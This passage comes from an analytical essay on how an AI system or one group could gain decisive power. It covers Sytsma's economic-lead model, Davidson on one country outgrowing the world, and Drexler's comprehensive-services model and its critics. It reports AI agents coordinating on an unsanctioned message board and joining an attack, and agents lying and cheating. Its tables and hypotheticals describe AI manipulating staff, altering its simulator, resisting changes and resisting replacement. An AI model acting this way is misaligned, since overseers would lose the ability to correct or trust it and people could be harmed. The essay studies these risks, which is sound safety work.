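The table does not imply a 50% chance of a 100-fold gap, because its results depend on parameter ranges that make a fading lead unlikely. When hardware is plentiful, the lead fades only if $\lambda_x\lambda_z$ exceeds $\beta\rho$. Because $\lambda_z$ is always negative, this cannot happen when $\lambda_x$ is positive, as it is in 62.5% of its range. When $\lambda_x$ is negative, $\lambda_x\lambda_z$ is at most 0.30 × 0.36, or about 0.11, while $\beta\rho$ averages 0.25 because $\beta$ and $\rho$ range evenly from 0 to 1. Only about 5% of random draws would meet the condition. The lead faded more often in the actual runs, about 21% of the time, because hardware shortages often weakened the feedback.

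Sytsma chose the range of 0 to 1 for $\beta$ and $\rho$ because there is no historical evidence about either. This is a reasonable way to explore what could happen, but it can't show how likely each outcome is, and Sytsma says the results are not forecasts.

The outcome depended mostly on the sign of $\lambda_x$. Judging from the ranges, $\lambda_x$ was negative in about 1,500 of the 4,000 runs and positive in about 2,500. The lead faded in more than half of the negative runs and reached 100-fold in only 82 of them, compared with 1,942 of the positive runs. If Sytsma had set the upper limit of $\lambda_x$ at 0.1 instead of 0.5, only a quarter of the draws would have been positive.

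The upper limit looks doubtful. Sytsma starts from estimates that AI software improves at a rate of 1.4 a year in logarithms and that automated research might make this four times as fast. Assuming that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader, Sytsma gets 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5. But this is a fixed amount added to the logarithmic technology gap each year, like $\phi$, whereas $\lambda_x$ makes the gap grow in proportion to its size. If the leader's technology starts out 1.6 times as good as the follower's, after five years it would be about 20 times as good with 0.5 added each year, and about 300 times as good with a $\lambda_x$ of 0.5.

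The head starts can also be very large. The longest, 24 months, puts the leader seven times ahead in technology, deployment and hardware before the feedback has any effect. That is far more than the gap between today's leading companies.

Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, but shows in an appendix that if it were an imperfect substitute, the size and timing of the gaps would change and a decisive advantage would still be possible. Sytsma's assumption that AI stays reliably under its operators' control matters more to the fear of AI domination. The leader in the model is a bloc made up of people, companies and competing AI systems, and it could become a hundred times as rich without any single AI making its decisions. Sytsma also does not claim that this wealth would let the leader coerce the follower.

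### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, puts a similar argument more simply in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If every country's economy grows at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. But once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Davidson thinks growth would then keep accelerating, though he notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed it up much. In his illustration, a country's output follows

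$$Y(t)=\frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is its starting output and $k$ is a constant. This is the $p=2$ curve from the discussion of head starts, on which the larger economy always grows faster. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and the other with 40%. When the larger bloc has covered 90% of the time to its theoretical blow-up date, it has 86% of world output, and at 99% of the time it has 98%.

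Growth would have to become very fast for a leader to win this way. Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) reports a forecast of 3.1% world growth this year, a rate that doubles output in about 23 years. Davidson's argument requires output to double every couple of years. At 3% growth, an economy 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If it stays 14 years ahead as growth speeds up to a doubling every two years, it will end up seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large as its rival.

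Trade makes it harder for a single country to win by economic growth alone. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it cut itself off, the rest of the world could keep trading and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output. He suggests the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and an eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's would give it 72%. But Britain's rise took four centuries and brought it to only 8%, so it is a weak precedent for one country producing most of the world's output. An alliance is a more plausible candidate, since the United States and its main allies already produce slightly more than half.

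No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and factories run by Taiwan's TSMC. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might reduce everyone's output to a third, but thinks a leader might accept that if growth were fast enough to make up the loss within weeks. The leader could also cut its trade ties gradually.

A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world would also set a precedent that some of its members could use against the others. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. Davidson expects a shared ideology, or a national government, to hold the bloc together.

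Davidson takes copying more seriously. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping factories in other countries, such as Germany, build robots there. Germany could tax the output, and its engineers could study the robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson thinks a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort of this kind, and he is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

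Copying technology can be slow. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, even though the technology of the Industrial Revolution eventually reached both.

One critic, apparently Kokotajlo, argued in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the LessWrong version of Davidson's article, that copying the leader's products would be too slow. If the leader's AI makes progress 100 times faster than people do, human engineers abroad will still need months or years to take a new product apart and copy it, and by then it will be obsolete. Davidson replied that the followers would have powerful AI too, perhaps bought from the leader's own companies. They largely agreed that a six-month lead could be enormous during a burst of AI progress, but disagreed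 about whether factories could multiply quickly enough for the leader to get half the world's useful equipment before the others caught up. Existing companies might also slow the leader down. ASML, for example, could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and deal with the runner-up.

Even overwhelming wealth might not bring control. In the same discussion, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson answered that such a large economic lead would eventually produce technology that could disable those weapons. If so, growth alone would not be enough, and the leader would still have to win by force.

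Growth on Earth must also end eventually, and followers could then catch up. Davidson suggests that a leader might make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources in space first, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A bloc with 90% of world output could keep its position by taking 90% of the new resources. A bloc with 60% might not be able to take nearly everything, because the others would have strong reasons to stop it.

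### A single company

A company is closer than a country to the classic fear, because its leaders, or an AI that controlled them, could direct it as one unit and refuse any sale that helped competitors. But it starts with very little of the world's machinery. Davidson supposes that a company has a monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of equipment, while the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. If the company's lead lasts nine more months, its equipment has to double every month to overtake everyone else's:

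$$\$1\text{ trillion}\times2^{9}=\$512\text{ trillion}$$

Davidson estimated that equipment would double in about a year once AI could do all human work. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months.

Davidson later decided that this was too pessimistic about the company's chances, because the calculation should start after AI had finished improving its own software and could design much better robots. In the comments he considered a lead of six months, a start of about $250 billion and robots that double every month. Six monthly doublings give only $16 trillion, so the doubling time would have to keep falling for the company to win. He still thought the company would probably fail, though he found its success surprisingly plausible.

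The company would also need governments to leave it alone while it built an industrial base that could make weapons. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize other people's without serious consequences. An AI agent that tried to win through growth would face the same danger, because some government would control the land its factories stood on.

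## Building AI as many services instead of one agent

One AI could gain control of the world through sabotage, persuasion or economic growth, but only if it pursues control and acts as a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler questions whether anyone needs to build such an AI. The report grew out of documents he shared between 2016 and 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers, many of whom equated advanced AI with powerful agents.

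Drexler's alternative is comprehensive AI services, a model in which general ability comes from many services, including some that develop new ones. Some of the products may be agents, such as self-driving cars, but no agent runs the whole system. If he is right, people could have superintelligent medicine, engineering and science without first creating anything that might try to rule them.

### Improving AI without a machine that rewrites itself

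Many writers after Good pictured the intelligence explosion as a single system rewriting its own program. Drexler thinks they mistook one odd way of improving AI for the only way. AI research consists of many jobs, such as inventing training methods, writing tests, searching for better network designs and laying out chips. None of them requires a system that can do everything. If AI can eventually do any human job, it can do these too, and automating each one speeds up the rest.

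Suppose one AI service designs a chip that makes experiments cheaper. Another uses those experiments to find a better training method, and engineers use that method to train the next chip-designing service. AI is now improving AI, perhaps very quickly, but no system has changed itself.

Drexler also argues that in the usual takeover story, developers would have an excellent AI researcher before they had a dangerous strategist. The AI in that story first gets very good at AI research, then uses that skill to become good at everything else, including strategy. Before it did so, its developers could give it ordinary research jobs and inspect the results. He sees no practical reason to build the whole process into one machine, since engineers normally prefer parts they can test and replace.

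He also denies that human supervision would slow the research much. Basic research needs little checking because it produces algorithms and building blocks, which do nothing in the outside world by themselves. Applications need more guidance, but their developers have to find out what customers want anyway.

This shows that an intelligence explosion does not require a self-rewriting machine. It gives no reason to expect a slower one, and Drexler thinks ordinary dangers such as crime and economic disruption may arrive sooner than people expect. The timing argument also depends on developers noticing when research skill starts to turn into other skills, and a system that can plan a year of experiments has already learned a good deal about planning.

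Developers might still end up with a powerful AI researcher that they neither understood nor trusted. Drexler suggests going back to earlier, safer versions and making several systems compete to write the shortest program that can learn a wide range of skills, such as translation, theorem proving and spacecraft design. The winner would be the program with the lowest value of

$$a\times\text{length}+b\times\text{computing cost}$$

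with most of the weight on length. A very short program has no room for geography, chemistry or a plan to take over the world, and it doesn't need them in order to learn. Developers could then teach it only what each service requires. The weakness is that a dangerous tendency might take up very little room, and a learner with no knowledge of the world gains some as soon as someone trains it for a practical job.

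### General ability from a collection of services

Drexler points out that the superhuman abilities that exist today belong to organisations. Aircraft makers routinely build airliners, which no one person could do. A chemical company needs chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and sales staff. They can train at the same time, because organic chemistry has little to do with accounting, and their manager doesn't have to master every subject.

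An AI system can develop specialised parts even when nobody plans them. Drexler describes a 2017 translation system that contained thousands of small networks and a component that chose a few of them for each fragment of a sentence. During training, the small networks specialised in different aspects of grammar and meaning. This kind of design can increase a model's capacity 100 to 1,000 times with little extra computation.

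A collection of services needs some way to send each job to the right one. Drexler suggests describing jobs and services as lists of numbers, so that similar ones lie close together. A common measure of closeness is

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{q\cdot k}{|q|\,|k|}$$

where $q$ describes the job and $k$ the service. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose the numbers stand for how much a job involves images, language and planning. Reading street signs might be (3, 1, 0). An image-labelling service at (4, 1, 0) has a similarity of 0.997, and a translation service at (0, 5, 1) has only 0.31, so the job goes to the image labeller. Real systems use far longer lists, and training sets the numbers. By 2018 the Chinese retailer Alibaba was already matching products to customers this way, with billions of entries.

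Drexler pictures services as tiles on a floor where every point is a possible job. When a job lands in a gap, a service that develops new services trains and tests a system for it. The first customer has to wait, but later ones don't. If the job is too unusual even for that, it passes to broader, slower and more expensive research services. General intelligence is then the ability of the whole collection to fill gaps. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, which restates the model four years later, calls general intelligence a property of flexible systems of services.

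Drexler writes that anyone who thinks a general agent could do something that comprehensive services could not has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, for instance as unworkable. This is true mainly by definition, since a collection of services that could not do some job would not be comprehensive. The definition does not specify how much overhead there is in passing work between services, or how often information is lost when this happens.

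### Why a bounded task gives no reason to seek power

Bostrom imagines an AI that seeks power because its goal is to calculate ever more decimals of pi. Drexler uses another of Bostrom's claims, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, to argue that not every superintelligence would behave this way. If that claim is right, a superintelligent system can have the goal of translating one sentence. Buying a data centre would not help it, because it would finish the translation long before the data centre opened.

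A service needs limits on its time and resources as well as a narrow goal. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky telling him around 1990 that even the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could lead a system to turn everything within reach into chess computers. The agent whose goal was exactly 32 paperclips had a similar problem. If a chess program must move within ten seconds on one computer, it gains nothing from a larger computer that would take weeks to acquire.

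A small calculation shows how tight the limits have to be. Suppose a job would take time $T$ with the resources at hand. The system could first spend time $s$ acquiring enough extra resources to work $m$ times as fast. That makes it finish sooner only if

$$s+\frac{T}{m}<T$$

A deadline removes an AI's motive to gain power only if it is short compared with the time that gaining power takes. Spending an hour acquiring computers can't speed up a translation that takes one second. But on a five-year project, spending one year to triple the speed cuts the total to two years and eight months. "Cure this disease within five years" is therefore a bounded task but not a short one. Drexler proposes dividing such projects into small jobs, which makes it important who divides them.

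Drexler also expects the pursuit of efficiency to keep services focused. Designers leave out what a job doesn't need, which is why a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. If developers penalise wasted computing, he writes, the parts of an AI research system will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". But this pressure removes only abilities that don't help enough to justify the computing they use. Knowing psychology makes a translator better, so a translation service would keep that knowledge, which is also useful for manipulating people. Limiting AI to bounded tasks removes a motive for seeking power more reliably than it removes the ability to do so.

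Power-seeking would not disappear from a world of services either. Services that earn money get more computers, and companies pay for better technology and secure software. Drexler compares this to a tropism, like a plant's growth towards the light, which needs no plan or will. But even if all the services were harmless, their owner could still be very ambitious. Drexler also thinks organisations that use AI services would naturally pursue resources and technology eagerly.

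### Keeping development apart from use

An intelligent machine doesn't have to learn on the job as people do. Drexler asks readers to imagine a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories. Everyone would still recognise the scientist's intelligence. AI developers can similarly release a fixed version of a system that doesn't change until they replace it. People then use the same version that the developers tested. A service that starts every job from the same state also can't build up a plan over several months.

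Self-driving cars are an example of how this arrangement can be cheaper as well as safer. If a dangerous situation occurs once in every 10 million kilometres, a car that drives 50 kilometres a day would meet it about once in 550 years, but a fleet of 100,000 such cars would meet it about every two days. The manufacturer can collect the fleet's data, retrain the software, test it and send it to every car. With $N$ cars, experience builds up $N$ times as fast, and each car bears $1/N$ of the cost of training. Drexler concludes that cars learning only from their own experience could not compete.

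The same arrangement gives one manufacturer control of 100,000 cars. A flawed update or an act of sabotage could affect all of them overnight. Central training makes isolated failures less likely but increases the risk that every car fails at once.

### Designing an aircraft with services

Engineering design is a hard test for Drexler's model, because a good design system needs the abilities that people fear in an agent. It has to understand the physical world, make complicated plans and talk to people. Drexler divides the work of designing, say, a small electric airliner among separate services.

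1. A conversational service asks the airline about its routes, passengers, noise limits and budget, and discusses sketches and earlier aircraft.
2. Another service turns the answers into technical requirements, such as a range of 800 kilometres, and goes back to the airline if two of them conflict.
3. A proposing service produces thousands of designs, and a simulator tests each one against the requirements.
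4. Critics look for faults in the surviving designs. One might specialise in battery fires, while another predicts what people living near the airport would object to.
5. The airline's staff choose from a handful of options, each with its costs, benefits and risks.
6. Monitoring services follow the finished aircraft in use, and developers use the data to improve the design services.

None of these services is responsible for improving itself or making sure that the aircraft gets built. People take part in the most important steps, and Drexler sees their involvement as valuable, not as a delay, because the design is meant to give them what they want.

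Whether an AI oversells its designs depends largely on how developers score its proposals. Let $V$ be the value of a design if the airline builds it, and $P$ the chance that the airline accepts it. If developers reward results, a proposal scores $P\times V$. An honest proposal worth 10 with a 40% chance of acceptance scores 4, while an oversold one worth 7 with an 80% chance scores 5.6. Drexler would score each proposal by $V$ alone, so that persuading the airline doesn't raise the score. Competition for customers could still lead to AIs that oversell.

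A single agent with the goal of producing the best aircraft would have to do all the same work, even if that work were hidden in a black box, as Drexler puts it. The agent would have some advantages. For example, it might notice that moving the seats would allow a smaller battery, which two services with separate jobs could both miss. But it would also have reasons to go beyond the design work, as the comparison below shows.

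| Stage | How separate services could go wrong | How one agent could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what people want | They miss something the airline never thought to mention | It settles on a goal that is easy to measure and sacrifices everything else to it |
| Proposing designs | The proposer exploits an error in the simulator | It does the same, or changes the simulator |
| Criticism | The critics share the proposer's blind spots | It judges its own work and can hide the faults |
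| Choosing | Staff pick the most attractive option instead of the best | It manipulates staff and regulators into accepting its favourite |
| Use | A fault falls between two services, and neither reports it | It resists changes that would interfere with its goal |

The failures in the middle column would mostly produce a bad aircraft, which can kill hundreds of people. Several of the failures in the right-hand column would also leave people less able to correct the mistake.

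### What the model does not rule out

Drexler acknowledges that comprehensive AI services would include building dangerous agents, and would make such agents easier to build. He expects someone to build general agents unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to. He hopes these agents would appear in a world that already had superintelligent advice and security services.

Drexler's own estimate of computing power suggests that many groups might try. In 2017 a computer that could do a million billion calculations a second cost about $150,000. Recognising images at roughly human speed took about a hundred-thousandth of its capacity. If equivalent work takes up a thousandth of the human brain, the computer has the raw capacity of

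$$\frac{1/1{,}000}{1/100{,}000}=100\text{ brains}$$

Similar comparisons gave 1,000 for speech recognition and 100 for translation. The brain fractions are rough guesses, and a computer with enough capacity still needs the right software and training.

In his 2019 review of the report, Peter McCluskey wrote that the model seems to rely on fairly responsible organisations developing services well before anyone else can build equally powerful AI. He found this plausible but considered it one of the weakest parts of the case. If cheap computers are enough to build such AI, a poorly funded start-up might take the risk of building an agent.

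Services that work as intended can also be used for bad purposes. Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, accepts that services could be safer and easier to control than agents, but worries about malicious users and about how hard it is to make AI systems aim at broadly beneficial outcomes.

Building AI as services does not guarantee that capability stays spread out, either. Services could automate AI research in many organisations or only one, and Drexler expects automation to increase the advantages of private tools and large corporate budgets. One critic imagined the United States making a secret breakthrough in computer hardware, so that other countries might copy its AI services but would lack the hardware to run them. A government or company with such an advantage could dominate the world using services that had no goals of their own.

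### What could happen and what will happen

Drexler often leaves open whether he is making a forecast. He writes that superintelligent services "will (or readily could)" come before superintelligent agents, which combines a prediction with a weaker claim about what is feasible. He says the model is both a description of how developers already work and a recommendation that they continue.

His strongest arguments are about what could be done. Researchers were already using AI to improve AI in 2017, on a small scale and without a machine that rewrote itself. A system with a short deadline and a fixed budget gains nothing by seeking power it can't use in time, which follows almost directly from what those limits mean. The success of human organisations is weaker evidence. It shows that specialists can do together what none of them could do alone, but people specialise partly because they learn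 slowly and live for only a few decades, and an AI might not need to specialise.

The claim that AI will develop this way is a prediction about developers' choices. They would have to keep tasks short, keep released systems fixed and use collections of services even where a single agent would be more convenient. Drexler expects them to, because he thinks general agents "offer no compelling value" once services can do the same work. Rohin Shah, in *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, concentrates on Drexler's early chapters, which he treats as the core of the model, and describes the later ones as speculation about how AI might develop and what that would mean for strategy.

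McCluskey compared the report to Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology, which aims to build things with atomic precision. Drexler first described tiny machines that could copy themselves. After people began to fear that these might multiply out of control, he recommended factories in which no single machine could copy itself. Most developers would clearly have preferred the factories, which were safer and had few drawbacks. McCluskey thought the incentives were less clear for AI, because it was harder to tell whether agents would have advantages over services.

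### Could many services add up to one agent?

Some AI safety researchers assumed that any group of highly rational systems would behave like a single agent. Drexler calls the case for this extraordinarily weak. It relies on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's proof that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising the expected value of some measure of success. But this kind of consistency is very easy to achieve. A system that does nothing is consistent, and so is one that acts only once, since it makes no other choices that could conflict with the first.

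The theorem also applies to each system separately, and a group of consistent systems can be inconsistent. Suppose three services rank designs A, B and C, and the majority decides. From best to worst, the first service ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no single ranking can explain the majority's choices.

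Drexler also points out that a customer can ask one AI service for a design and then ask a competing service what is wrong with it. Treating the two services as one agent assumes that the customer can't do this, or that the services have already agreed on their answers. Whether advanced systems would collude in this way is a separate question.

These arguments show that a collection of services need not be an agent, but they don't rule out that it could become one. A company's employees want different things and often disagree, yet the company can pursue profit for a century. Drexler expects services to routinely interact in unintended and harmful ways. He also notes that evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors, and calls for further study of how to prevent something similar in AI.

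An agent is most likely to emerge from the services that coordinate the others. In the aircraft example, the airline's staff set the goal and choose the design. If they let one service set the goals, assign the work, judge the results and remember everything from one project to the next, that service would effectively be an agent, and the other services would be its tools.

### Would agents outperform services?

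The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay that AI systems that only provide information would lose out to systems that act. An agent can trade or drive without waiting for a person to approve each step. It may also learn better, because it can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem.

Drexler does not cite the essay, but his report contains a reply to much of it. A service can be an agent with a limited job, such as a self-driving car or a system that chooses its own experiments within a day's computing budget. Drexler objects to open-ended goals, and a system does not need one to have the advantages in learning that Branwen describes.

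The argument about speed is harder to answer. Suppose a project has 200 steps, and each takes the AI one minute to do and a person ten minutes to approve. The project takes about 37 hours if people approve every step and just over three hours if they approve none. If they check only ten milestones, it takes five hours. Checking only milestones can therefore avoid most of the delay, but a competitor who skips those ten checks too will still finish first.

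Some researchers fear that an agent trying to cure cancer might kidnap people for experiments. Drexler would divide the work among many services and leave patients, doctors and regulators in charge of the decisions that affect people. McCluskey guessed that the extra checking might delay a cure by hours to months, and expected most people to accept that. He couldn't think of a realistic case where the delay would give someone a strong reason to use an agent. A reader suggested high-speed share trading, where computers already act much faster than people can supervise them.

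A person who wants to get richer may have a stronger reason to build an agent. Services can research a market or write software, but someone still has to decide what to do with them, whereas an agent with the goal of making money needs no further instructions. Drexler describes a system with internet access and the goal of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts, which could bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid. He admits that people who build open-ended money-makers present "particularly difficult problems", which is hard to reconcile with his claim that general agents offer no compelling value.

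Agents might also do better than separate services because they keep everything in one system. McCluskey noted that modules make ordinary software easier to develop but seem less important in machine learning. Drexler argues that specialised services would still help. In his example, a car that has learned only from roads has rarely seen a child chase a ball, which is common in playgrounds. It could get that knowledge from a service trained on people's behaviour in many settings. But one large system trained on both roads and playgrounds would have the same knowledge, so the example supports broad training more than separate services.

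Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler several times, thought the ideas were important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. Running a company is one of the hardest cases for the model. A chief executive has to balance hiring, products, debts and lawsuits for years, and a mistake in one area may cause problems in another much later. A person could still choose between strategies that services suggest, but only while they understand how the choices fit together. An AI that took over the whole job for five years would have plenty of time to benefit from gaining power.

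It can also be hard to tell a service from an agent. Drexler sees no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents. McCluskey thought developers could probably agree on the cases that matter, but admitted that memory complicates the distinction. A translation program that forgets each sentence after translating it is clearly a service, but a personal assistant that studies its user for years to serve that user better has a goal that extends far into the future.

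McCluskey was about 50% confident that comprehensive services and a normal degree of vigilance by developers would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe. He suggested treating the difference between limited and open-ended goals as a fire alarm. If developers find they can't compete without giving their systems open-ended goals, they will know that the danger is high and something is wrong with the services model.

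## Whether AI has developed as services or as agents

Drexler published his services model in January 2019, a month before OpenAI described GPT-2, an early ancestor of today's language models. Almost eight years later, we can compare his model with what companies have built. Drexler offered it partly as a recommendation, so services could still be safe and practical even if his prediction failed. But the failure would show that developers prefer to build something else, and his model can protect people only if developers follow it.

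The services model and the older picture of one powerful agent lead to different expectations on four questions.

| Question | If AI develops as services | If AI develops as one powerful agent |
|---|---|---|
| What can each system do? | Specialised systems each do a narrow job | One general system does nearly everything |
| How free is it to act? | It does bounded tasks with limited time and resources | It acts indefinitely towards a lasting goal |
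| Who develops it? | Many competing developers | One project, far ahead of the rest |
| How does AI improve AI? | Separate tools do separate research jobs, and people set the direction | One system redesigns itself |

The question about developers is the weakest test, because Drexler accepted that a single organisation might own most of the services.

### One general model in many roles

The expectation that AI would develop as specialised systems has held up worst. One language model can now translate a contract, write a program and answer a medical question. Companies adapt the same general model to particular jobs with extra training, instructions and tools.

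Even cheap models tend to be general. Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that Meta's Muse Ember scored 36 on its index and Muse Wonder scored 44, but that Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task. A customer who wants to save money can buy a weaker general model instead of a specialized one.

An early online exchange about the services model anticipated this. One participant suggested that every service could run on the same learning algorithm without becoming more like an agent. Another mostly agreed but predicted that someone would then build a general agent because it would be so profitable.

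Bounded tasks are still common, though some have become very long. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by the programmer Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into the programming language Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. The job had a clear end, but 11 days is long enough that the deadline alone would not remove an agent's motive to acquire more computers.

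Personal agents have no finishing date. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that on December 2 OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Meta sells a rival agent, Muse. McCluskey had proposed treating open-ended goals as a warning that AI was departing from the services model, and these products come close to having such goals. But they still serve a user who can disconnect the accounts, which makes them much less worrying than an agent with a lasting goal of its own.

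The leading AI companies are still close together in capability, but very few others can afford to train a frontier model.

AI research looks most like what Drexler described. At Google DeepMind, AI systems help with many separate jobs, and in October people were still involved in most code changes. In November, Epoch AI reported testing six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

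The research jobs are separate mainly because companies organise the work that way. The same general model can write the code, suggest the next experiment and interpret the results, so a company could combine those jobs without inventing a new kind of system.

### Are copies of one model one agent?

Suppose a buyer and a seller both let Claude negotiate for them. One copy negotiates for a lower price and the other for a higher one. The copies have identical weights, but they are two agents in this negotiation because they have different instructions and owners and don't share memory.

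Whether copies of a model would work together depends on their goals. If each copy's goal is a high score on its own task, the copies may compete even though they are identical. But if training had left the model with a goal about the world, such as preventing its developer from ever replacing it, every copy would share that goal, and a million copies could pursue it without having to agree on whose goal mattered most.

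Copying also changes how the risk is distributed. If each training run had an independent 1% chance of producing a model with a hidden aim like this, about ten of 1,000 separately trained models would have one, and the other 990 might help people catch them. If the 1,000 were all copies of one model, there would be a 99% chance that none had the aim and a 1% chance that all did.

Agents can also coordinate without a shared memory or an order from their owner. METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board before the July attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to cooperate. Only about 700 of them joined the attack, so they did not behave like a single agent. In September 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents in recent incidents had coordinated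 towards goals that nobody had specified.

It makes sense to count each copy of a model as a separate agent when describing everyday work. But the number of separately trained models matters more for the risk of a takeover, because a flaw that arises in a model's training is present in all of its copies.

### How Drexler revised his model

Drexler reviewed the report in 2023 and thought its abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from what he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but now argued that a general model makes specialisation easier because developers can adapt it to a focused role. Language models also supported his distinction between learning and acting, since they learn a great deal from text without acting in the world.

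He conceded more about agents. In 2019 he had argued that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a collection of services. In 2023 he said that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened this argument by putting so many abilities into one system. General agents might therefore be easier to build than he had thought.

Drexler also saw a danger that his report had not covered. A language model with no goals of its own may still play the part of a system that has them, including one that plans to conquer the world. If it does this while connected to real tools, it hardly matters whether the goals are real. He still expected the main threat to come from people who used AI irresponsibly, maliciously or to gain power.

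Drexler's later essays put more weight on how people combine AI systems. He introduced a June 2025 essay in *AI Prospects* with the claim that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". A general model might, for example, divide up a job and pass the parts to other models. His retrospective *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, online by January 2026, describes the state of the art as "a pool of resources, not a creature". *The Resource Frame*, which he revised that month, explains that people expect a creature because every intelligence they have known came from evolution, and animals that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants. Developers, by contrast, select AI models for how well they do tasks.

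Drexler had proposed a division of labour for engineering design, and the retrospective also extends it to large projects of every kind. He calls the result "agency architectures", using "agency" to mean an organisation, and compares it to the way people send spacecraft to the Moon even though nobody understands the whole project. He thinks such a structure could produce trustworthy results even if not every component is trustworthy.

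Drexler believes that AI has developed as services, as he proposed, because companies increasingly combine several components and so-called agentic software mostly organises work on particular tasks. This is partly true, but if a general model counts as a resource and a personal agent as a way of organising tasks, it has become hard to say what evidence would contradict his account. Drexler says he is analysing options rather than making predictions, so his essays are better evidence of what people could build than of what they will build.

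Drexler's argument about selection also has a gap, because developers increasingly select models for finishing long tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) uses "wanting" in the behaviourist sense, to describe what a system does, not what it feels. A system that finishes an 11-day job despite crashes and wrong turns has to keep steering back towards the result, which looks from the outside like wanting it. He could reply that the wanting stops when the job is done. That reply works for translating a program, but not for a personal agent whose job never ends.

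### General ability from a network of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind build on Drexler's model. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any task people routinely do, and argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general by itself.

In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report. One agent takes the request and asks a second to find company filings and market news. A third extracts the revenue and profit figures, a fourth writes code to analyse the trends, and the first combines the results. The group can produce the report even if no member could do so alone. Such a group might act like a company, with aims that none of its members has, or more like a market, in which prices coordinate agents that pursue their own ends.

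The economic argument for many agents is that using the best model for every job wastes money, so customers will want many cheaper agents and a way to send each job to the right one. Shared technical standards already help agents find and use one another's tools. Tomašev and colleagues think that a group of agents could develop general ability gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better system for dividing up the work. There might be no obvious date when it began. They suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information.

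Many agents already interact with one another. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, describes parts of the internet filling up with AI systems that run social media accounts and talk among themselves. A network like this could spread new skills quickly, although lively conversation does not amount to general intelligence.

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: the rules of the market in which agents trade, minimum safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation. The market rules draw on *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which classifies agent economies by whether people designed them and how far they are sealed off from the human economy. Every agent would have an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner. An agent would have to put down a deposit before taking a risky job, and would lose it if it behaved maliciously or negligently. Circuit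 breakers would slow or stop trading if activity rose suddenly, as they do on stock exchanges.

One rule could charge agents a high fee for adding an entry to a shared database that is 95% redundant and a low fee for adding new, verifiable information, because repetitive material makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. Other rules would limit the computing power of any group that was growing dangerously fast. The hope is that visible transactions between agents will be easier to regulate than the hidden reasoning of a single mind.

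The main objection is that one model may become general before any network does. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could complete only software tasks that take people less than three hours. Claude's 11-day translation of Bun shows that this premise quickly became outdated. Tomašev and colleagues also note that the agents in a network may be copies of one model, which would help them work together. The network would then have much the same weakness as a single agent, because one flaw in training would affect every part of it.

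In the proposed market, agents also have to stay off the open internet and real financial systems unless someone has approved the connection. Dots already send real emails and spend real money, so regulators would have to move existing agents behind barriers that their users may not want. Whoever ran the central register of agents would also become an attractive target for anyone seeking power.

### A predictor without goals

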